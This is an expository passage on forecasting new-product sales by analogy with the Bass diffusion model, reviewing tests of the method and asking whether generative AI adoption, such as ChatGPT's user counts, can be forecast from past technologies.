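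Nobody has properly tested these methods against each other. One obstacle is that the true market potential is hard to establish even in hindsight, because sales may still be growing or buyers may have moved to a newer product.

### Choosing the older product

The simplest way to find p and q is to ask managers which past product the new one resembles. This lets them use knowledge that no database contains, but it has the weaknesses psychologists found in unaided recall. Goodwin and colleagues cite research by Bolton in which the first analogy still dominated people's judgment after they had seen better ones.

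Forecasters can avoid this choice by using averages for a product group. One published list gives p and q for 54 products in five groups, including electrical appliances. In 1981, Lawrence and Lawton proposed only two groups, industrial and consumer products, each with its own set of values. The broader the group, the less its average reflects a particular product. Dishwashers and hair dryers are both electrical appliances, but in Albers's data dishwasher sales peaked after 24 years and hair dryer sales after 6.

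In 1985 Thomas proposed a method closer to structured analogies. The forecaster scores past products for similarity on factors such as the economic situation, buyers' behaviour and the marketing strategy, then keeps the most similar ones. The forecaster takes a weighted average of their values for the new product, giving more weight to products that share the features that matter to consumers. In an invented example, if one product has a q of 0.50 and a weight of 0.75, and another has a q of 0.30 and a weight of 0.25, the new product's q would be 0.45.

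Thomas's method requires the forecaster to explain why a product counts as similar. However, his list has 25 factors, many of them vague, such as "buying situation", and setting the weights requires either a costly survey or more expert judgment.

In nearest-neighbour methods, a computer finds the past cases closest to the new one on a set of measured characteristics. Ilonen and colleagues used this approach in 2006 to group countries by similarity and estimate mobile phone use in each from the curves of its neighbours. The forecaster decides how many neighbours to include. Using more reduces the influence of any one odd history but brings in less similar cases. People also choose the characteristics, so the computer can match products precisely on features unrelated to how they spread.

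Regression estimates how p and q vary with product traits, then calculates values for the new product from its traits. It can use every past product, including dissimilar ones. One useful trait is the time between a product's development and its launch, which the company knows in advance. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) found that a longer delay went with a lower p and a later peak.

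A regression with few products and many traits can fit past data and still forecast badly. Albers describes a 1999 study by Bähr-Seppelfricke of 20 durables and telecommunication services, which used traits such as whether a product saves time or makes a good gift. Her equations contained 15 estimated numbers and explained 85% of the variation in the data, but their predictions for data left out of the estimation were not very satisfactory.

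Goodwin and colleagues found that averaging several products works better than relying on one, but there is a technical objection to averaging p and q directly. The two numbers work together, so their separate averages may describe a curve that looks like none of the originals. Albers demonstrates this with the video recorder, treating it as 40% colour television, 30% radio and 30% telephone answering machine:

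| What the forecaster averages | p | q | Sales peak after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The older products' p and q | 0.0140 | 0.674 | 5.6 years |
| The shapes of their curves | 0.0063 | 0.695 | 6.7 years |

For the second row, Albers averaged the time of peak sales and the peak year's share of all sales up to then, and calculated p and q from those averages. Video recorder sales actually peaked after 7 years. His curve explained 83% of the variation in sales up to the peak. The curve from averaged coefficients fit worse than a flat line at average sales and put the present value of the product at about twice the true figure.

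The idea is sensible, and averaging peak times is easy to explain to managers. But Albers chose the weights himself for a product whose history he already had, so the example doesn't show how accurate his version would be before a launch. It does show that the method of averaging can matter a great deal, although some of the gap between the two forecasts comes from their different estimates of m.

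### The satellite television forecast

Bass and his colleagues called their method for the satellite forecast "guessing by analogy". Their choice between colour television and cable mainly affected how fast the forecast would rise. Colour television sales peaked after four years in Albers's data, so that analogy would have implied a steep rise. Cable also resembles satellite more closely because customers pay for both by subscription. That is a plausible reason for the managers' choice, although products paid for in the same way do not necessarily follow similar curves.

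Accounts differ on what the survey of potential customers contributed. Goodwin and colleagues say that p and q came from cable and m came from elsewhere. The University of Notre Dame's *The Bass Model In Action* reports that p and q also came from the survey, combined with the histories of similar services. *DIRECTV* fits either account. If the survey helped determine p and q, the result is less clearly a success for the analogy.

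The forecasters themselves called their forecast "quite good", but a rival forecast gives some idea of how hard the task was. According to Time's *Cable Gets Dished*, media analysts around the time of the launch expected satellite television to gain 8 to 10 million customers by 2000. Satellite Today (2000) reported an average of almost 5,800 net new subscribers a day over five and a half years, which comes to about 11.6 million. The analysts' forecast was roughly 15% to 30% too low. One analyst quoted by Time thought satellite services might take 1% of cable's growth over the next five or six years, but by 1999 they were adding three or four subscribers for every one cable added.

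So the growth of satellite television was not obvious in advance, and a good forecast made in 1992 deserves some credit. But the managers had only two analogies to choose from, and a random choice would have picked the same one half the time. The five yearly figures are also not independent tests, because a product that sells well in its second year is likely to have more subscribers in every later year. There is also a selection problem, since a company whose forecast failed badly has less reason to publish it.

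The five years from 1994 to 1999 also covered too little of the curve to show whether the forecasters had the right market potential. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office reported, in *Direct Broadcast Satellite Subscribership Has Grown Rapidly*, that subscriptions kept growing quickly from 2001 to 2004, when they passed 17% of American households.

Two products can have similar adoption figures for five years even if their later sales differ widely, as a made-up comparison shows. The first product, from the worked example, has a million potential buyers, p at 0.03 and q at 0.38. The second has two million potential buyers, p at 0.0165 and q at 0.30. After one year they have 36,000 and 38,000 adopters, and after five years 331,000 and 336,000. A forecaster who used either curve to predict the other would seem very accurate for five years. But sales of the first product peak after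 6.2 years at 111,000 a year, and sales of the second peak after 9.2 years at 167,000 a year.

### When the older product's record is incomplete

Borrowed values can be no more reliable than the sales data they come from, and many sales series lack the product's first years. Goodwin and colleagues rejected products launched several years before the data began, such as turntables, for which they had no figures before 1980. But they kept home radios, with data from 1950, and corded telephones, with data from 1982, though Americans had already used both for decades.

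The effect on p can be large. Suppose an older product follows the curve in the worked example, but its records begin three years after launch, when about 150,000 people already own one. The remaining sales still fit the Bass equation perfectly, so the fit does not reveal the missing years, but p comes out at 0.087 instead of 0.03, q at 0.32 instead of 0.38, and m at 850,000. A forecaster who mistakes the first recorded year for the launch will conclude that sales peak after 3.2 years instead of 6.2. For a new product with a million potential buyers, the borrowed values of p and q would predict 97,000 adopters in the first year, compared with 36,000 from the full record. In 2006, Jiang and colleagues published a correction for the missing early data, with adjusted values of p and q for 39 products.

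Other series stop before sales reach their peak. Because real sales do not follow the equation exactly, fitting it to such a short series tends to place the market potential, m, close to the last recorded total. The fitted curve then needs a q that is too high to reach that low ceiling so soon, and its p is usually too low as well. Albers cites work by Van den Bulte and Lilien showing that, on average, when extra years of data raise the number of observed adopters by 10%, the estimate of m rises by 5% and p by 15%, while q falls by 10%.

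Forecasters who estimate m separately still have this problem, because the past product's faulty m has already distorted the p and q they borrow. The error seems smaller than the one caused by missing early years, though. If the right values are 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, a record one such step shorter would give about 0.026 and 0.42. The forecast peak would still come after 6.2 years, because the two errors offset each other, but it would be 119,000 a year instead of 111,000. A record that stops much earlier would distort the forecast more.

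The Finnish students ran this risk when they forecast demand for television on mobile phones in 2004, using the Sony Walkman and DIRECTV as analogies. They predicted that the service would reach 10% adoption after 3.3 years and 90% after 16.4. DIRECTV had been on sale for only about ten years, and satellite subscriptions were still growing, so its record provided little evidence about the later part of that curve. The students reported very wide confidence intervals.

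A product with a complete record is usually old, which creates a different problem. Goodwin and colleagues found signs that q has risen over time for consumer electronics, so a curve from the 1960s may be too slow for a product launched today. A forecaster could estimate the trend in q and adjust the old value, but the 2014 review found no research that had tried this.

Long records also come mainly from products that succeeded. Michelfelder and Morrin cite estimates that between 33% and 60% of new products fail, and a product withdrawn after a year leaves almost no data for fitting a model. Lilien and colleagues call the result a success bias and advise forecasters to include the probability of failure. If a product has a 40% chance of failing with negligible sales, a forecast of 100,000 buyers in some year becomes an expected 60,000. That average is useful for deciding whether to invest,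 but the likely results are about 100,000 buyers or almost none.

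## Tests of analogy-based sales forecasts against actual sales

The satellite television forecast covered only one product, so nobody can tell from it whether cable was a good analogy or a lucky choice. Goodwin and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2013, with 21 new products and several ways of estimating p and q from older ones. Other researchers have used the early sales of past launches, internet searches and a company's own records.

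### Twenty-one new products and 23 older ones

Goodwin and colleagues started with yearly sales of 97 kinds of electronic goods, supplied by an American trade association. They dropped older products with fewer than five yearly figures, and those whose sales gave nonsensical parameter values, such as a negative p. They kept 23 older products, including black-and-white television and the fax machine, and 21 that went on sale from 1996 onwards, including DVD players, digital cameras and smartphones.

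The researchers used the Bass model to forecast each new product's sales in every year. They kept m the same and changed only the source of p and q. The simplest source was a published average. The second was a set of older products drawn at random, with the draw repeated 1,000 times, and the third was the older products most similar to the new one. They measured similarity by scoring every product on 13 characteristics, such as whether it was portable, whether a small business would find it useful, and how many days a person on an average income would have to work to buy it. The fourth source was a regression that estimated p and q from most of the same characteristics.

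The table gives each method's scaled percentage error, averaged so that products with more yearly figures count for more. The last column leaves out the personal video recorder because several methods forecast it so badly that it distorts the averages.

| Source of p and q | Average error | Without the video recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Published average of 13 products (Lilien and colleagues) | 103.1% | 89.7% |
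| Published average of 9 products (Jiang and colleagues) | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| One older product chosen at random | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| The most similar older product | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| The three most similar | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| The five most similar | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| All 23 older products | 53.3% | 50.5% |
| Regression on product characteristics | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| The best older product, chosen with hindsight | 30.1% | 29.8% |
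| A curve fitted to the new product's own sales | 13.7% | 14.0% |

The last two rows use sales data that nobody has before a launch, so they are not forecasts, but they help locate the error in the other rows. A fitted curve misses by 13.7% because real sales do not follow the Bass equation exactly. One reason is that the data include second sets and replacements, while the equation describes first purchases. The error rises to 30.1% because no older product spread in quite the same way as the new one. The largest increase, from 30.1% to 64.9%, comes from picking the wrong older product.

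A better way of choosing could not close all of that last gap. With 23 curves to pick from, one will often lie close to the new product's sales by chance, and no characteristic known before launch would have pointed to it. The 30.1% limit also applies only to forecasts based on a single product. For smartphones, the best single product gave an error of 45.1%, but averaging the three most similar products gave 29.0%.

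### Similar products did little better than random ones

Choosing the most similar product gave an average error of 64.9%, compared with 69.3% for a random choice. Goodwin and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.33).

The errors they published for each product look slightly more favorable to similarity than that. The most similar product beat the average random choice for 15 of the 21 new products, and a signed-rank test on these errors gives a P value of about 0.09, or 0.04 without the personal video recorder. But a few very bad matches can raise the average error of random choices, and in that case a single random choice would also beat the average more than half the time. Similarity may have helped somewhat, but clearly not much.

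One likely reason is that the similarity score mixed useful characteristics with irrelevant ones. In the regression, only a few characteristics were related to q, including the product's price in days of work, whether its main use was entertainment, and whether people would replace it within five years. The similarity score also counted whether the product was portable and whether it recorded music, which may have nothing to do with how fast it spreads. People have the same difficulty when they choose cases by surface similarity.

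Choosing analogies from the same product group does not seem to help either. Goodwin and colleagues compared published values of p and q for 54 products in five groups, ranging from farm equipment to consumer electronics. After allowing for launch date, market size and the length of the sales record, they found no significant difference between the groups. With so few products in each group, they could have missed a modest difference, but a forecaster has little reason to assume that two products will spread alike because both are kitchen appliances.

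Goodwin and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found nearest-neighbour methods forecast better than linear regression. One is *Forecasting with cue information* (Nikolopoulos, Goodwin and colleagues, 2007), and the other is a study by Ilonen and colleagues that estimated mobile phone use in one country from its growth in similar countries. In the electronics data, the two methods were almost equally accurate as long as the forecaster used five neighbours. The mobile phone study was not a real forecasting test, because it used sales in similar countries from the same years as the sales to be predicted, and a forecaster would not have had those figures yet. In their 2014 review, Goodwin and colleagues make the same criticism of a study that predicted sales of music albums from other albums.

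### Why averaging helped

When Goodwin and colleagues drew older products at random and averaged their p and q, the error fell from 69.3% with one product to 53.3% with all 23. Most of the improvement came from the first five or six products. With more products, the results also varied less between draws, so averaging reduced the risk of a very bad forecast.

Forecasts using all 23 products were more accurate than the average random choice for every new product. Part of this advantage probably comes from averaging, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

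The average of all 23 older products was more accurate than the single most similar one for 17 of the 21 new products. Relying on one older product can lead to a large error. For DVD players, the forecast from the most similar product had an error of 113%, compared with 15.7% for the average of the five most similar.

A master's thesis, *Applicability of diffusion models to forecast sales of Health Tech products* (Vergara Manrique, 2018), comes to the opposite conclusion. It recommends forecasting from one similar product instead of an average of several, because the average fit some products much better than others. Vergara Manrique used the sales records of a health-technology company in the United States and China. He averaged p and q over products that had reached the end of their lives and compared the resulting curve with the sales of products still on the market. For six American products,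 the curve explained an average of 73% of the variation in sales, with a range of 19% to 95% for individual products.

His results do not fully support that recommendation. An average that suits some products badly may still be safer than a single product, which could suit them worse. He also notes that curves fit better when p and q come from a product's own sales, but a forecaster does not have those sales data. The average from the Chinese market explained 77% of the variation in American sales, slightly more than the American average did, which suggests that it is hard to tell which past products are relevant.

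### Faster imitation after 1995

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the older products share, which probably explains why the sixth or seventh product added so little. In the electronics data, the shared error was that the older products had spread more slowly. Goodwin and colleagues fitted this equation to the 44 products:

q = 0.449 + 0.485D − 0.0086n − 0.0201Dn

D is 1 for products launched after 1995 and 0 for older ones, and n is the number of yearly sales figures. The equation includes n because estimates of q tend to be too high when they are based on only a few years of sales.

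Goodwin and colleagues overstate the average rise in q between the two periods by taking it to be 0.485. Because the equation also multiplies D by n, 0.485 is the predicted rise for a product with no sales figures. The new products had ten figures on average, and with n at 10 the predicted rise is 0.485 − 0.201, or about 0.28. This is consistent with their finding that the regression underestimated the new products' q by an average of 0.26.

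A rise of 0.28 is still large. With ten yearly figures, the equation gives a q of about 0.36 for an older product and 0.65 for a newer one. A similar equation gives a p of roughly 0.018 for both periods. In a market of a million buyers with that p, the older q gives peak sales of 99,000 a year after 7.9 years, while the newer q gives 172,000 a year after 5.4 years. A company that used the older q to forecast sales of a newer product would expect its busiest year two and a half years too late and build little more than half the capacity it needed.

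How a forecaster should correct for the rise depends on its cause. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet strengthened word of mouth, which would affect most products. They also cite Decker and Gnibba-Yukawa, who attribute faster growth in high-technology markets to rapidly falling prices. If prices are the reason, a forecaster should raise q only for products whose prices will fall quickly.

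A forecaster in 1995 could not have clearly told from these data whether there was an upward trend among the older products. All the older records ended in the same year, so the earliest products also had the longest records. A low q for black-and-white television could mean that people imitated one another slowly in the 1940s, or only that its record was 49 years long.

The rise in q also helps explain why the published averages did badly. The products behind them had first sales figures in 1964 and 1974 on average, compared with 1979 for the 23 older products, and the average from Jiang and colleagues underestimated q by 0.19. Goodwin and colleagues speculate about two other reasons. They had removed products with unusual sales patterns from their own data, which someone using a published average cannot do. Lilien's and Jiang's lists were also meant to help forecasters pick a single analogy,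 not to supply an average for a group.

The published average that performed worst overall still gave the most accurate forecast of all eight methods for four products, including adapters for internet telephone calls. A company that tested the methods on only one launch could easily have chosen the one that was worst overall.

### What to compare an error of 50% with

Goodwin and colleagues compared different ways of using analogies to forecast sales of 21 products. Nobody forecast sales of these products by judgment alone, so the study does not show whether forecasts based on past products are more accurate than managers' unaided forecasts.

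For comparison with companies' forecasts, Goodwin and colleagues cite Tull's average error of 49% and a 2002 survey by Kahn. Firms in Kahn's survey reported an "average percentage accuracy" of about 40% for new-to-the-world products, which Goodwin and colleagues presume means an error of about 60%. Wright and Stern (2015), in *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series*, describe the survey as managers' own reports of their accuracy, which averaged 58% for new products of all kinds. Most of the forecasts extended no more than three years ahead, and they may have been single totals rather than yearly figures.

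The companies also had to estimate the size of their markets, whereas Goodwin and colleagues took market size (m) from the new product's later sales. They point out that every method had this advantage. However, m was also one of the 13 characteristics in the similarity score, and the regression used it to estimate p and q, so those methods benefited from hindsight twice.

Fitting m in hindsight may also have made forecasts somewhat less accurate for products whose sales were still rising when the data ended. The smartphone record had only seven sales figures, so the fitted m may well be too low. A low m combined with an older product's lower q gives a forecast that is too low in most years.

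The study does not compare the methods with a simpler benchmark, such as a flat forecast. If a product's sales rose in equal steps from 10,000 units in the first year to 100,000 in the tenth, a flat forecast at the true average of 55,000 a year would have a scaled error of 45%. That is slightly better than most of the methods in the table, even though the forecast contains no information about how sales will grow. It does, however, require knowing the average in hindsight. Without this comparison for the 21 real products, readers cannot tell how much the borrowed p and q contributed.

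In their 2014 review, Goodwin and colleagues knew of no research on how well managers forecast a new product's yearly sales using judgment alone. They expect managers to do badly, because people in experiments have trouble extending even a straight line and cannot accurately forecast exponential growth. This is reasonable, but people in those experiments were continuing a series they could see, while a manager planning a launch has no sales history to extend and may know a good deal about the product.

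### Forecasting from the first thirteen weeks

Companies that can wait a few months have an easier task. Wright and Stern wanted to predict what share of people would have tried a new product by the end of its first year, using only the first 13 weeks. They took 12 earlier launches and calculated how much of the year-end figure each had reached by a given week. By week 13 the average was 31%, so:

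year-end trial = trial after 13 weeks ÷ 0.31

If 6% of doctors have prescribed a new drug by week 13, the method forecasts that 19% will have done so by the end of the year. It uses no information about the product, its price or its advertising.

They then tested it on 34 other drugs, using data from a panel of British doctors. They compared it with a straight line and with the exponential-gamma model, which assumes that each person has a constant chance of trying the product and that this chance varies between people. The table gives the average percentage errors for the weeks up to the end of the year and for the year-end figure alone.

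| Method | Weekly path, from week 13 | Year-end, from week 13 | Weekly path, from week 26 | Year-end, from week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 25% | 41% | 13% | 25% |
| Exponential-gamma model | 20% | 28% | 12% | 15% |
| Average of 12 earlier launches | 12% | 26% | 7% | 13% |

Wright and Stern report a 43% reduction in error for the weekly sales path from week 13. The error in the year-end forecast, which managers are more likely to care about, fell only from 28% to 26%. Still, the method matched or beat a statistical model fitted separately to each drug, and anyone can apply it with a calculator.

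The results also show why fresh data matter. Wright and Stern first checked the method on the 12 launches, predicting each from the other 11. The year-end error of forecasts from week 13 was only 13%, compared with about 28% for the model, but it doubled to 26% on the 34 new drugs. The 13% had been out of line with the errors from week 12 (26%) and week 16 (18%), and Wright and Stern had estimated the week-13 figures for the American launches from the weeks on either side.

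Eight of the 12 earlier launches were groceries, such as biscuits, salad dressing and mayonnaise, yet they helped to predict how doctors would take up new drugs. The conditions of the launch mattered more than the type of product. Wright and Stern also had data on 19 groceries from controlled test markets, where shops stock a new product at once. Trial grew much faster there than for outwardly similar groceries on national sale, reaching 60% of its year-end level by week 13. A forecaster who applied that figure to the drug in the example would predict 10% instead of 19%.

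They also applied the method to 47 brand extensions that other researchers had studied. It predicted that an average of 5.35% of households would try each product by the end of the year, and the actual average was 5.7%. Errors for individual products could cancel out in these averages.

### Using internet searches to estimate the size of the market

To forecast sales of video games before launch, when there are no early sales to use, Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes (2025), in *Analogy-based life cycle forecasts with pre-release buzz*, used online searches for games that belong to a series. An earlier game in the series serves as the analogy, and the number of searches before release helps to estimate the market potential, which Goodwin and colleagues had to take from hindsight.

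Searches were useful for forecasting as early as 18 weeks before release, and including them made forecasts of a game's lifetime sales up to 21% more accurate. Searches explained more for some generations of a game than for others, so a company cannot assume that a relationship found for the last game will hold for the new one.

Drexel News Blog's *How a New Model Effectively Predicts New Product Sales Prior to Launch* (2026) promotes the method as a way to avoid costly consumer surveys and biased expert judgment. The 21% figure measures what searches add to an analogy, so it doesn't show that the method would beat surveys or experts. Sequels are also unusually easy to forecast this way, because the earlier game is an obvious analogy. Schaer and colleagues discuss how the approach might extend to entirely new products, which have no such predecessor.

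Jun, Sung and Park (2017), in *Forecasting by analogy using the web search traffic*, used web searches in place of an older product's sales. They compared searches with sales for various products in the United States and South Korea. Searches for a product tended to rise before people adopted it, and they tracked adoption closely over the product's whole life. Searches for the same technology in the two countries were also related, although people used different languages and search engines.

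Jun and colleagues then applied the method to plug-in hybrid cars in South Korea. Their comparisons show that searches and adoption moved together in past data, but not whether the forecast for hybrid cars was accurate.

### A comparison with Dell's own forecasts

The closest thing to a direct comparison between analogies and a company's own forecasters took place at the computer maker Dell. Companies usually forecast sales of new products from market research or executives' opinions, according to Kellogg Insight's *How to Predict Demand for Your New Product*. But most new computers are updates of old ones, so a company like Dell has many close analogies in its records.

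In *Forecasting new product life cycle curves* (2019), Hu, Acimovic and colleagues, one of whom worked at Dell, plotted each past product's sales from launch to withdrawal. There were 170 launches, according to an appendix by Hu, Acimovic and colleagues (2017). The researchers grouped the curves either by known product characteristics or with an algorithm that put similar shapes together, then used a typical curve from a group to forecast a new product's sales. The algorithm's groups gave better forecasts, which agrees with the electronics study, where obvious characteristics were a poor guide to how a product would sell.

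They also tested several curve shapes. A fourth-order polynomial fitted past sales best, but triangles and trapezoids gave the best forecasts for new products. These shapes rise and fall in straight lines, and the trapezoid has a level stretch in between. The polynomial is more flexible, so it also fits chance variations in one product's past sales that do not recur.

The best combination had an average error about 2% to 3% lower than that of Dell's own forecasts. This gain is small, but it may be useful to a company that sells as many computers as Dell. Dell's forecasts also came from a large company's forecasting process, so they were probably harder to beat than one manager's unaided guess.

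The gain was much larger at Turtle Beach, a small firm with fewer resources for forecasting. The method improved accuracy there by 73% for established products, according to *Launching new tech?* (2018), a university news item about the research. The contrast suggests the benefit of analogies depends heavily on how good a company's forecasts already are. Because the 73% figure is for established products, it does not show how much a small firm would gain when forecasting sales of a new one.

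## Whether the adoption of AI meets the conditions for forecasting from past products

Dell's forecasters could draw on 170 earlier launches of similar products. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images in response to a request, has no such record. Writers compare it with the personal computer, the internet, Facebook and electricity, and the forecast depends heavily on which they pick.

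The sales tests suggest four conditions for forecasting from past products. There should be several comparable products, because averaging five or six works better than relying on one. People should take up the new product about as quickly as they took up the old ones, a condition that failed for electronics after 1995, when q rose. The forecaster needs a ceiling on adoption (the market potential, m) that does not come from the new product's later sales. Finally, adoption should mean the same thing in every year and for every product, because otherwise nobody can check the other three conditions.

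### Estimates from 18% to 78%

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three American surveys from the end of 2025.

| What the survey measured | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| Share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs (Real-Time Population Survey) | 41% |
| Share of the labour force at firms that use language models (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | 54% |
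| Share of the labour force at firms that use any AI (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | 78% |

Most of the gap comes from what each survey counts. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, so a count of firms mainly describes very small businesses. The 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees employ 56% of workers and use AI the most. None of these estimates is wrong, but a forecaster would get a different adoption curve from each.

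The Census Bureau also changed its survey question in November 2025. It had asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use in any business function. Under the old question, adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, to a little under 10%. In December, adoption was 18% under the new question. Between the two series, the reported rate rose by 159% in manufacturing and 47% in professional services. A forecaster who joined the two series would see adoption nearly double in three months and calculate a q that is much too high.

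According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the new series stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. It shows neither a fall nor rapid growth, and it will not have the four yearly figures that a Bass curve needs until the end of 2028. Some writers had inferred from the old question that adoption had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used it to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%.

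A forecaster looking only six months ahead may not need to compare AI with a past product, because the bureau also asks firms about their plans. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and by the end of June the actual rate was close to that. This is only one success over a short horizon, but few of the analogies in this field have even one.

The Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, comes closest to a consistent measure because its questions have not changed since 2024. The quarterly series from Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, rises from 45% of adults in the third quarter of 2024 to 62% in the second quarter of 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* shows 60.8% in the latest wave, from August 2026. Use at work fell further, from 45% of workers in May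 to 40.5% in August. A typical wave includes roughly 3,000 workers, so sampling error alone would rarely produce a drop that large. Either some people stopped using AI at work or the mix of respondents changed in a way that the survey weights did not correct. The Bass model cannot represent the first possibility because it assumes that people who adopt a product never stop using it.

### A curve for ChatGPT

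*OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, collects OpenAI's reported counts of weekly ChatGPT users. These counts at first appear to fit the Bass model well. The Bass curve used here takes the average values for p and q, 0.03 and 0.38, starts at ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, and has a ceiling of 5.5 billion, roughly the number of people online in 2024. All figures in the table are in millions.

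| Date | Reported weekly users | m = 5.5 billion, q = 0.38 | m = 2 billion, q = 0.38 | m = 2 billion, q = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 | 197 | 72 | 100 |
| End of March 2025 | 500 | 576 | 210 | 452 |
| October 2025 | 800 | 768 | 279 | 684 |
| September–October 2026 | 1,200 | 1,199 | 436 | 1,192 |

The first curve comes within one million people of the latest figure only because its ceiling, m, was chosen afterwards. Adjusting m can make almost any p and q match the figure for a single date. With a ceiling of 2 billion, the same p and q give 436 million. Nobody in 2022 had good grounds for preferring a ceiling of 5.5 billion, which includes everyone online in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. The curve also fits the early figures poorly, at almost twice the reported number in both November 2023 and August 2024 (392 million against 200 million on the later date).

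A fairer test uses only what a forecaster knew at the time. In November 2023, a forecaster with these values of p and q would have had to assume a ceiling of 2.8 billion users to match the 100 million reported by then. That curve predicts 609 million users for September 2026, about half the true figure. By the end of March 2025, the implied ceiling had risen to 4.8 billion and the forecast to 1.04 billion, which is reasonably close but covers only a year and a half.

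The last column of the table shows a curve with a ceiling of 2 billion users and a much higher q of 1.0. It fits the four dates about as well as the first curve, but the forecasts are very different. In the first curve, growth peaks in early 2029 and ChatGPT has 3.6 billion users at the end of 2030. In the second, growth peaked in spring 2026 and the total levels off just under 2 billion. A q of 1.0 is high compared with about 0.65 for electronics launched after 1995, but that is weak evidence against the second curve, because imitation may have sped up again.

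OpenAI, which has far better data than any outsider, also got the timing wrong. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) cites a report that the company reached this level about seven months later than it had projected. Growth slowed in autumn 2025 after users reacted badly to a new model, GPT-5, and competition increased. A curve with a constant q cannot represent growth that slows for a season and then recovers.

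### Weekly users are not first-time adopters

Somebody who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never returned counts as an adopter in the Bass model but not as a weekly user. The choice of measure matters most in the early data. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023. The 5.5 billion curve gives 29 million for January, far below the monthly count, but by November it is far above the weekly count.

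Companies also announce round numbers when it suits them. ChatGPT's reported total rose by about 200 million between October 2025 and the end of August 2026, then by another 200 million within two months. The apparent acceleration is probably because ChatGPT had passed "over 1 billion" some time before the announcement, or because the two figures were not exact counts. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that OpenAI reports weekly users while its competitors report monthly ones. Google says that a billion people use its Gemini app each month, but many of them presumably use ChatGPT too, so adding the figures together would not give a total for generative AI.

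Paying customers are the nearest equivalent to the first purchases in Bass's data. Their number rose from at least 59 million in February to over 100 million in December 2026, about 8% of weekly users. It has grown faster than the number of weekly users, but the company has published too few figures to fit a curve.

Surveys of adults are a stricter test of the average p and q than user counts, because the ceiling, m, cannot exceed 100%. Even if every American adult eventually uses generative AI, those values imply that 7% did so by August 2024 and 19% by May 2026. The survey found 45% and 62%, and no possible value of m would raise the forecast that high.

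The shape of the adoption curve also differs. American adoption rose by about 45 percentage points in the first 21 months after ChatGPT's launch and by only 17 in the next 21, a pattern closer to that of a blockbuster film than a household appliance. ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide grew by about 100 million in the first year, 200 million in the second, 500 million in the third and 400 million in the fourth, which fits the textbook S-shaped curve. Which past product AI resembles therefore depends on whether a forecaster uses the American survey or OpenAI's announcements.

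Adoption may be nearing a ceiling in some groups. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who use ChatGPT rose from 58% to 61% in the year to February 2026, after rising 15 points the year before. The share rose from 41% to 55% among people aged 30 to 49, and from 10% to 19% among those over 65. But Pew also changed its question that year, so the slowdown among the young may partly reflect the new wording.

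### The computer, the internet and Facebook

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) makes the most careful comparison with past technologies. It copied the wording of government surveys that began asking Americans about computers in 1984 and about the internet in 2001, so its measure is nearly the same for all three technologies. Two years after launch, 39.6% of adults used generative AI, compared with about 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the personal computer after three. A later version of the paper puts the generative AI figure for late 2024 at 45%.

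These comparisons depend on the launch date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues use 1981 for the computer, when the IBM PC came out, and 1995 for the internet, when it opened to commercial traffic. They say they chose these dates based partly on ChatGPT's answers, which leaves the dates open to question, and they acknowledge that three popular computers, including the Apple II, were already on sale in 1977. In 1984, 25% of workers used a computer for their jobs, close to the 27% who used generative AI for theirs in 2024. Computers took three years to reach that level if counted from 1981, about as fast as generative AI's two years, but seven if counted from 1977.

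Facebook has the same problem. An AFP report, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), puts its time to a billion users at six years, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* puts it at eight and a half. Both figures are defensible, because Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004, opened to the general public in September 2006 and announced its billionth monthly user in October 2012. A difference that large in the older product's age would greatly change the p and q borrowed from it.

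The early records are also missing. The government survey included no questions about computers until 1984, so it does not cover the years when adoption began. International estimates of internet use go back to 1995, but they combine figures from regulators and service providers and do not separate use at work from use at home.

It is even harder to decide what makes a past product comparable. In their first surveys, Bick and colleagues found that the people who used generative AI at work resembled those who had used computers at work in 1984. Both groups were younger, better educated and better paid than other workers, though men used AI more than women did, while women had used computers more because so many secretaries used them. This is good evidence that the computer helps to predict who will use AI at work. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly AI will spread, because the price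 of entry has fallen. A family that wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy expensive hardware, and only 5% of adults used one outside work. Forty years later, people could use ChatGPT for free on a device they already owned, and 34% used generative AI outside work.

Free apps therefore seem a better match than computers for the spread of first use. But ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in three years, according to PYMNTS, while Google Maps, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube each took five to eight years. A forecaster who used the average of those four times would have predicted ChatGPT's milestone years too late. All four apps were also very successful, so they can't show how often free apps lose their users.

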